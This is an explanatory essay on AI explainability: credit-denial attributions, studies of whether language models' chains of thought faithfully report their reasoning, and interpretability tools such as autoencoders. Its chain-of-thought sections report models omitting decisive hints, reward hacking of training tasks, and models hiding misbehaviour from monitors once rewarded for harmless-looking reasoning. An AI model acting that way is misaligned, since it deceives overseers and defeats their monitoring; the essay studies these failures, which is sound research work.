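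Schuster and Boge point out that researchers usually have no known correct explanation to compare an attribution with. They think agreement between methods can increase trust, but only if each method gives consistent results in related cases, because several methods may all be wrong. For example, LIME with equal weights and SHAP both give A a score of 0.4, and a reader can't tell from that score that removing A has no effect.

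Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. A faithful explanation must describe the model's behaviour accurately, but a list of features doesn't specify which behaviour it describes. "The score was high because of A" could mean that A was enough to make it high, which is true of the loan model, or that the score would have been lower without A, which is false. People have to decide which meaning they need and justify the measure by how they will use the explanation. This seems right, and it means that a general claim that a method is "faithful" is hard to interpret unless the task is specified.

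### Reasons for refusing credit

American law provides a test of this view. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In 2025 the federal regulator withdrew its guidance on how this applies to complex algorithms, but the requirement remains. Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances.

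Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons. Their method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant's score with that of an approved reference profile. It then divides the difference among the factors and lists those with the largest shares.

The reasons given in a denial notice can depend on the reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues favour a profile close to the cut-off for approval, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying. The official interpretation suggests a similar comparison as one method. The Wells Fargo researchers also allow it, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on each measure. A notice based on such a profile might list income as a reason for denial even when the applicant's income was already high enough for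 approval.

It is harder to decide how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems that raise her score for risk of default, measured in log-odds. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two problems, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two problems would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

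Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in the original loan example. There, correcting only A or only B changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason, although the two marks are the only reasons for the high score. Shapley values do better in that example because they credit both. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that works for both cases. They argue that a lender using Shapley values has to explain why a fair division of the score should decide what applicants learn, given that the notices are also meant to help them. The lender could at least check each proposed notice by running the model with the listed problems corrected.

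### Where attributions help

The best evidence for feature attributions comes from cases where they have exposed faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether newsgroup messages were about Christianity or atheism. It classified about 94% of the held-out test messages correctly, which would have persuaded many people to trust it. LIME, an attribution method, showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test messages came from the same collection, so measuring accuracy on them could not reveal the problem.

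In further experiments, people without expertise in machine learning used LIME to pick which of two classifiers would work better on new data, and to improve a poor classifier by choosing words for it to ignore. These are good tests because they measure whether the explanations help people choose or improve a classifier. If removing a suspicious word makes the classifier better on messages from a different source, the explanation was useful even if its weights were only roughly right.

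Used in this way, an attribution only suggests a hypothesis, which people then check by other means, as the mathematicians who studied knots did. Even *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which calls for the field to change direction, credits explanation methods with helping people debug and improve models. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should work on foundations before inventing more methods, but acknowledges the opposing view that quick methods can give practitioners useful insights without being rigorous. That view is reasonable when a wrong hint wastes a developer's afternoon, but much less so when the attribution is the final answer, as it is for an applicant who receives a notice and cannot run the lender's model.

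Attributions are also better at revealing a fault than at ruling one out. Suppose the law forbids the lender from using mark A. For an applicant with both marks, removing A doesn't change the score, and LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives A almost no weight, so an auditor who looked only at her case might conclude that the model doesn't use it. But an applicant who has A and not B scores 0.9 entirely because of A. The auditor would have to run the model on applicants without B, with and without A, to discover this.

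## Do language models report their own reasoning faithfully?

The auditor had to run the loan model on applicants who differed in a single mark to find out what the model relied on. A language model seems not to need such tests, because it can write out its reasoning in ordinary words. Researchers call the reasoning text a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes that it needs the third side, calculates 5² + 12² = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30.

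There is some reason to read this as a record of how the model got to 30. The model takes its own earlier text as input, so once it has written "13", that number can affect the sum. Models also tend to solve more problems when they write out the steps first. But reasoning can come before an answer without causing it, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out. The same opaque network produces both the steps and the answer, and it learned to write steps partly from texts in which people explain their work. It might have answered 30 even without the steps, perhaps because the problem appeared in its training data, and written them only because steps usually come before answers in such texts.

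The same paper tests for this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. If the model already answers 30 after the first sentence, the later sentences probably made no difference. The test doesn't settle whether the reasoning is faithful, because text written after the answer was fixed may still describe the computation correctly, and text that did affect the answer may leave out something important.

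### Four conditions

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a chain of thought to count as a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance:** each step makes a difference. If someone changes "the third side is 13" to "the third side is not 13" and the model still answers 30, that step was idle.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer comes from the reasoning and not from something else. Suppose the question includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model writes its usual steps but ends with 32. The steps are not why it answered 32.
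- **Completeness:** the text discloses every factor that was critical to the answer, though it need not report every multiplication in the network.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning follows the proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three conditions, because a faithful account of bad reasoning will be unsound. Barez and colleagues accept for this reason that soundness is not strictly required, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. Only the first three matter for telling a faithful account from an illusory one.

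Some failures are visible in the model's written reasoning. In one kind of error, a model calculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gives the correct perimeter, 30. Using 16 would have given 33, so the model must have obtained the 13 in some way that it did not write down.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Most unfaithful explanations can't be detected by reading them, so researchers add something to the prompt that could sway the model's answer and check whether its explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's example multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by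 as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the order of the options.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They asked each question with and without a hint, and counted only the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation was not more likely to be complete.

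In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights. The models answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. A language model then judged whether the reasoning in those cases showed that the answer depended on the hint. By that standard, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters explained almost none of the difference in rates between models.

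These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young also used a second method, which first searched the text for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three judges. The two methods gave quite different results for the same texts:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
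|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every text mentioned the professor, but only about half showed that the professor's opinion had decided the answer. A text can mention a hint and appear to weigh it against other evidence, yet not show that the model would have answered differently without the hint.

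A single percentage is a poor measure of a model's faithfulness. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in Chen's experiment, 59% in one by James Chua and Owain Evans, and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference from Chen's result mainly to more explicit hints, a possibly updated version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Comparing Chen's figures with Young's therefore can't establish that models have become more faithful. Comparisons within one experiment are safer. In Young's, the newer DeepSeek model acknowledged hints more often than the older one, and Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-V3, which had not been trained to reason at length, mentioned hints only 7% of the time.

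Models mention the hint much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning text in about 87.5% of Young's cases and in the final answer in about 28.6%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it 93% of the time in its reasoning and never in its answer. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, but the reason may only be that final answers are short. In either case, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

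### Contradictions without a planted hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same thing happens with ordinary questions, which rarely mention what a Stanford professor thinks. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and put each question to 15 models ten times. One answer in each pair should be yes and the other no.

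In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When the places were reversed, the same argument would have led to yes, but the model wrote that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents and again answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. A reader who saw only one of these arguments would find it reasonable and have no cause for suspicion.

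Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors fitted a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4% and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unfaithful on only two pairs (0.04%) when it wrote out its reasoning at moderate length, but did slightly worse when given much more room to reason. It then hallucinated reasons for a yes or a no on some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

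Besides switching arguments, models often changed the facts, for instance by giving a film different release dates in the two questions. This suggests that the models leaned towards an answer before they produced reasons for it. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a different wording may instead bring up different facts from the training data, which the model then reasons from faithfully. However, they could partly predict the leaning from the network's internal activity before it had written any reasoning, though they call their evidence preliminary.

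The low rates for the best models, including the 0.04%, are also minimums, because the test detects unfaithful reasoning only where it leads to a contradiction. A model that has learned both release dates will answer both questions correctly, and the pair will pass even if the written reasoning had nothing to do with the answers.

Other researchers change the input and check whether the explanation changes to match. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this with photographs. An image editor removed one object, such as a backpack, from each of several thousand pictures, and eight models answered a question about each picture before and after the edit. Faithful reasoning should mention an object more often when removing it has a large effect on the answer probabilities. The chains of thought did not reliably do so, and sometimes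 omitted an object that had a large effect while mentioning one that had almost none. Explanations that the models wrote after answering matched the measured effects more closely, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the chain of thought were the model's actual reasoning.

A model's account of its reasoning can also be uninformative without being false. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports some cases in which the reasoning text gives the wrong cause, and others in which it gives no wrong cause but nobody could have used it to predict what the model would do.

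### How the text and the computation come apart

In a few cases, researchers have compared a model's account with what happened inside it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

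The model gave this explanation after its answer, not in a chain of thought, but the likely reason for the mismatch applies to both. The network learned to add because training strengthened whatever produced the right digits. It learned to explain addition from human writing, in which people carry the one, and nothing in this training required its explanation to match the method it uses.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch within a chain of thought when they gave the model a trigonometry problem too hard for it to work out, along with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. The internal trace showed that it had arrived at 0.8 by working backwards from the 4. These examples show that such mismatches happen, but not how often. The tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts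 the researchers tried, and they chose to publish successful cases.

Barez and colleagues think that some mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its computation is built into how these networks work. Text presents steps one at a time, while the network does many things in parallel and may reach the same answer by several routes. Asked for the square root of 144, it might both recall the answer and calculate it. If someone deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning, it would still answer 12. This resembles the loan applicant with two marks, whose score stayed the same when either one was removed. The deletion doesn't show whether the line had no effect on the answer or was one of two sufficient causes.

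A small experiment shows how training can make a written step irrelevant. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained tiny networks on arithmetic that wraps round at 97, as a clock wraps round at 12. A typical training example was

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

since −1 and 96 count as the same number. After training, the researchers replaced the number in the written step. If 18 becomes 50, a network that works from its written step should answer 50 − 19 = 31, while one that works directly from the question should still answer 96.

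Networks trained on correct examples used the written step to calculate the answer. The researchers then corrupted some of the written steps in the training data but kept the final answers correct. The networks continued to use the step until the corruption passed a certain level. Above that level, they still wrote the step down but increasingly ignored it and calculated the answer from the question. The researchers suggest that a single subtraction is easier to learn than a multiplication and a subtraction, so networks learn to use the written step as long as it is reliable enough. Internet text also contains plenty of faulty working, but it is uncertain how far a result from three-layer networks applies to large models.

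### Is an incomplete account unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text about a vast computation has to leave things out, and the hint may be one of them. They gave hints to three small models, and the usual test labelled at least 80% of the resulting texts unfaithful. They then put those texts through two other tests, which a text passed if the model's answer changed. In the first, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. In the second, they adjusted the model's weights to make it unlearn a single step. In some settings 60% of the texts passed the first test, and for one model at least half passed the second.

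Passing these tests means that the text, or the knowledge in one of its steps, affected the answer, but a reader may still not learn why the model answered as it did. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for option C that never mentions the opinion, and the argument might then lead it to choose C. The argument would be a cause of the answer, but the reader would not know why the model had argued for C. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that hints can affect answers in this way, partly through reasoning that never mentions them.

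They also tried asking repeatedly. If the model leaves out the hint only to save space, some of its texts should mention it. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts did so was close to 90% for one model, though it stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in formatting or in data attached to the question, more attempts made little difference. Even the 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. If each text has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

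1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A user normally reads one text, and on these figures it would leave out the hint about seven times in eight.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint is not necessarily unfaithful, but they do not claim that chains of thought are generally faithful. The dispute is partly about what people need from a model's account of its reasoning. A doctor who wants to know whether a model considered a drug's side effects can learn something from a partial account. But a defendant who wants to know whether his neighbourhood counted against him needs an account that includes every decisive factor, so the hint tests measure the right thing for him.

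### When the work has to pass through the text

The best argument for reading chains of thought is that models may need them to solve hard problems. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next word. For a longer calculation, it has to write steps down in the text and read them back. Several researchers cited by Barez and colleagues therefore argue that the chain of thought is part of the computation on difficult tasks. A model could find the perimeter of a small triangle without writing anything down, but it probably couldn't carry out a long, complicated plan that way.

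People who monitor models for misconduct may learn a good deal from a model's written reasoning even when it is incomplete, because they need only some sign of a harmful plan. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues found that this text could reveal when a model was exploiting flaws in its training tasks to get a high score without doing the work.

But better results with a chain of thought do not prove that the written reasoning caused the improvement. In some experiments, models solved problems they had previously failed once researchers added meaningless dots, which gave the network more computation but no written reasoning. Models trained on corrupted reasoning steps have also done about as well as models trained on correct ones. Barez and colleagues conclude that faithfulness has to be tested task by task.

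Training can also remove the evidence that monitors look for. Baker and colleagues found that models rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning learned to produce it but continued to misbehave.

Rewarding informative reasoning seems more promising. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had one model read another's reasoning and predict its answer to an altered question, such as the same question without the hint. They then trained the model being read to write reasoning that made these predictions correct. This raised the predicting model's score for detecting the influence of hints by 35 points. On more general changes to the question, the gain was only two points, and the training did not carry over from hints in favour of an answer to hints against one. The models may have learned mainly to report the kind of influence that the training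 covered. Before the training, larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones, which is evidence that the problem will not disappear as models grow.

People also can't easily rely on another model to spot unfaithful reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a language model that judged texts written by a Qwen3 model averaged about 57% across five sets of examples, where guessing scores 50%. A detector that used the Qwen3 model's internal activity averaged about 75%. The judge had only the text that a human reader would see, and a plausible text contains few signs of whether the reasoning is faithful.

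### How much research depends on it

To study how researchers use chains of thought, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, dated between April 2024 and June 2025, that mentioned the technique in their abstracts and were at least eight pages long. GPT-4o read extracts from the papers and sorted them by how much they relied on the reasoning text. In 152 papers, the text served as an explanation for human readers, but the main results did not depend on it. Another 186 used it in their methods as an account of the model's computation, for example to diagnose errors, and 31 relied on it for safety, such as detecting deception.

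These last two groups make up the 217 papers, or 21.7%, whose central claims depend on the chain of thought being faithful. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes can be dangerous, at 14 of 35 papers on medical AI and 14 of 37 on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. Suppose a car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a road sign, and the written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe the text will look for the fault in detection rather than classification. The count is approximate, because a language model did most of the sorting from extracts, though people checked the papers in the high-risk fields. It covers only papers written before most of the 2026 experiments. Barez and colleagues found no month-by-month decline in the share of papers that relied on chains of thought this way.

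## Can a network be read from the inside, or built to be readable?

If a model's written account of its reasoning is unreliable, people can try to examine its computation directly. Anyone with the model's files can record its activations, the outputs of its internal units, but these are long lists of numbers that are hard to understand on their own. Interpretability researchers have built several tools to interpret them. Others think this comes too late and that developers should build models people can read from the start.

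### What a probe can show

The simplest tool is the probe, a formula that can flag likely errors from a network's activations. Researchers can also fit a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. If it classifies new reviews correctly, the activations contain information about sentiment.

The network may still not use that information. For example, a probe might recover each advert's length from the activations of a network that predicts rents from adverts, even if length had no effect on the predicted rent.

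*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a thousand tests on noise will produce about fifty false alarms.

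The paper repeats the exercise on BERT, a language network, with random weights. With 300 sentences from film reviews, some activations appeared to correlate significantly with mood, and a probe did better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests deals with the stray correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, and probably arises because a random network still passes on traces of its input, so "awful" and "wonderful" produce different activations. The paper therefore recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network. If a probe does nearly as well on the copy, it has found little that the network learned.

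### Splitting an activation into features

A single unit in a network rarely stands for one thing. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units and letting the combinations overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It rewrites an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

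Each d is a fixed direction the autoencoder has learned, each f gives the strength of that direction in this activation, and b is a constant. There are many more directions than numbers in x, but only a few f's can be above zero at once. Training adjusts the directions until the sum comes close to the original activation.

A language model then labels each feature with a description, such as "mentions of contracts", based on passages in which the feature is active. To score the label, a program marks words in several passages, sometimes where the feature was active and sometimes where it was not, and a language model tries to identify the correct markings from the label.

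In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this procedure on Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the models and on copies with random weights, which were useless at predicting text. In the larger models, the labels for the random copies scored about as well as the labels for the trained ones.

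The scores do measure something, since the labels scored close to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each word's usual input numbers with fresh noise. But much of what they measure seems to come from the text rather than from training. A feature that is active whenever "Tuesday" appears is easy to label, and a random network can contain such a feature because it processes the same word similarly each time.

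Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different words activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random copies, they still responded mostly to one word or a few. So training does create structure for an autoencoder to find, but a good average label score is poor evidence that the autoencoder has found it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network, and these partly random autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests.

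### Descriptions in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a more recent tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. It uses two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for making the recovered activation match the original. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, so the tool's output can include things that no researcher thought to look for.

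Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the developers chose this design because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. Instead, they count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. But such a description can still contain false statements. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continued, the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details, or hallucinations.

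Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced these errors by rewarding true statements about the text and penalising false ones only during a short period at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

They also found good evidence that the descriptions contain information. They asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to guess when a book was written, a blogger's age, or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen guessed more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.

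In another test, Qwen had to do clerical jobs with a broken tool, and sometimes invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations at those points included phrases such as "mock license records". A method that produced such descriptions consistently would be very useful for catching hallucinations, but the results varied widely between training runs.

Companies already use these descriptions to audit models. According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers used them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned one. In those cases, an auditor has no text to check the description against.

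### Changing an activation

To show that a reading identifies a cause of the output, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the output changes as the reading implies. When a model is asked who the mother of the author of *Frankenstein* was, a probe might detect "Mary Shelley" in the middle layers. But the model could still have produced "Mary Wollstonecraft" without using that information, because her name often appears near the book's title.

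Biran and colleagues (2024) ran a better test, described in the survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026). They found that models often fail at such questions because they identify the person in the middle too late, when few layers remain to work out the rest. They inserted an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. This corrected some of the wrong answers, so the activation must have contained something the rest of the network could use. Other studies in the survey found that models skipped the middle step on some questions and relied on a direct association.

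These experiments can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that removing part of a network may change nothing because another part takes over, just as removing one late payment left the loan applicant's score at 0.9. Inserting an activation can also switch on a pathway the network would not normally use, so the output changes as predicted but for the wrong reason.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

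Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether causal experiments lead to a single explanation. They trained a tiny network on a simple logical task called XOR, in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to compute it, including these two:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

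An explanation of the network must specify which method the network uses and which units carry out each step. Suppose someone thinks the network uses the method on the first line and a certain unit represents "A or B". To test this, they run the network with both inputs at 0 and record that unit's value, then set the unit to that value while the network processes the inputs 1 and 0. If the explanation is right, the network should behave as if "A or B" were false and answer 0. An explanation passes if every swap of this kind has the predicted effect.

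The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so Méloux and colleagues could search it exhaustively. They tested two methods of computing XOR as explanations of the network. Both passed perfectly, with 159 ways in all of matching their steps to the units. They also found 85 smaller circuits inside the network that could do the task alone. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logical steps, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

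Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, apparently because it left less of the network unused.

Many of these explanations describe the same method and differ only in which units they name, so the totals are less alarming than they look. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that somebody has to show why the problem would disappear. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

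Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any of the 85 circuits would correctly predict the network's answers. But an engineer who wanted to remove a faulty step would need to know where it was, and she would look in different units depending on which explanation she used.

### Can these tools predict what a model will do?

An explanation can also be judged by how well it helps someone predict a model's behaviour when the prompt changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Adam Karvonen and colleagues describe CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which creates such tests from realistic conversations. The program runs a model 30 times on each prompt. Another language model looks for surprising behaviour, suggests causes, edits the prompt to test them, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

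In one conversation, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain animation code that included a function with two settings, "max" and "min". The function picked a random whole number from 0 to one less than "max", then added "min". With settings of 10 and 2 it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When CHIVE renamed the settings "a" and "b", Gemma made it in only one.

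Further edits supported the idea that the names had caused the error. The names "upper" and "lower" produced it about 57% of the time. Adding a comment to explain what "max" and "min" actually did lowered the error rate only to 73%, and removing all the surrounding code did not lower it.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims. One, for example, was that renaming the settings would change how often the error occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read each conversation and estimate the probability that the claim was true. In other runs, Claude could also use one of three tools to examine Gemma's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. They repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions.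 The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| What the predicting model could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| The conversation and an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| The conversation and a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| The conversation and a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

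None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Results were similar for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the detail that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. On closer examination, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated that the detail caused the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims. Many descriptions contained weaker clues, but these added almost nothing to the information the predicting model already had from the conversation.

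Some descriptions were misleading. When a user asked about the goals of streamers on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and Gemma stopped using it when the researchers changed the default. But the descriptions of Gemma's activations suggested that it was thinking of famous streamers, and xqc is one. Reading them led the predicting model to lower its estimate of the probability that changing the default would affect Gemma's choice from 56% to 32%. The descriptions may have been right about what the activations contained, but they pointed to the wrong cause of that choice.

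The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier studies, where researchers had trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. In those cases, it often helps to look for an active concept that the prompt doesn't mention. But the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually one of many details in the prompt, and the activations also reflect the irrelevant ones.

The predicting model could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test therefore doesn't apply to methods that intervene in the network. Nobody knows how high a score is possible, because some edits may have effects that can't be predicted without trying them.

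CHIVE also covers only causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal, and people can find those by making the edit themselves. Auditors most need these tools for questions that no simple edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the checkable cases as a bad sign for the others. That seems reasonable, though a tool that is bad at predicting the effects of renaming a variable could still be good at detecting such suspicion.

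Bazzani and Mossing's later work offers a possible explanation. They redesigned the natural language autoencoder to read many layers and earlier parts of the text, which improved most of its results but not its ability to detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

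### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to judge the same kind of claim about their own behaviour. After training on about 37,000 examples, Qwen3-8B did much better on new conversations, including simulated safety audits, which were not part of its training. It also got better at judging whether a planted hint had changed its answer, although its training had not targeted hints. Hase and Potts's training had carried over much less. A far larger Qwen model also improved, and both Qwen models came close to Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy on new conversations.

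Llama 3.1 8B, when trained on the claims about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. The models had apparently learned patterns that any observer could learn from the same examples, so the result does not mean that they had learned to observe their own workings.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. Their explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made strong models' predictions worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

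### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin thinks people should avoid these difficulties in important decisions by not using black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful. If it matched the model in every respect, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. If it is wrong about 10% of cases, a defendant or patient has no way of knowing whether theirs is one of them.

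Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, at least when the data is organised into meaningful columns, such as age and number of convictions. One of her example models predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. On data from Broward County, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could check them in a minute and object to them, for instance because they treat young men and young women differently.

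Rudin also argues more generally that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. This is a good reason to look for a simple model before using a complicated one, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple one exists. The argument is also less convincing for images and text, where somebody has to turn pixels or words into meaningful quantities before a short formula can use them. Deep networks succeeded in particle physics partly because they could do this themselves. If an opaque model for reading scans really does find more tumours than a readable one, choosing the readable one means missing some patients' tumours.

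Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, are a compromise between an opaque network and a readable formula. To grade arthritis from X-rays, for example, a network first estimates quantities that doctors have named, such as how narrow the joint is and how many bone spurs it has. A simple formula then calculates the grade from those quantities alone. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that number and see how the grade changes.

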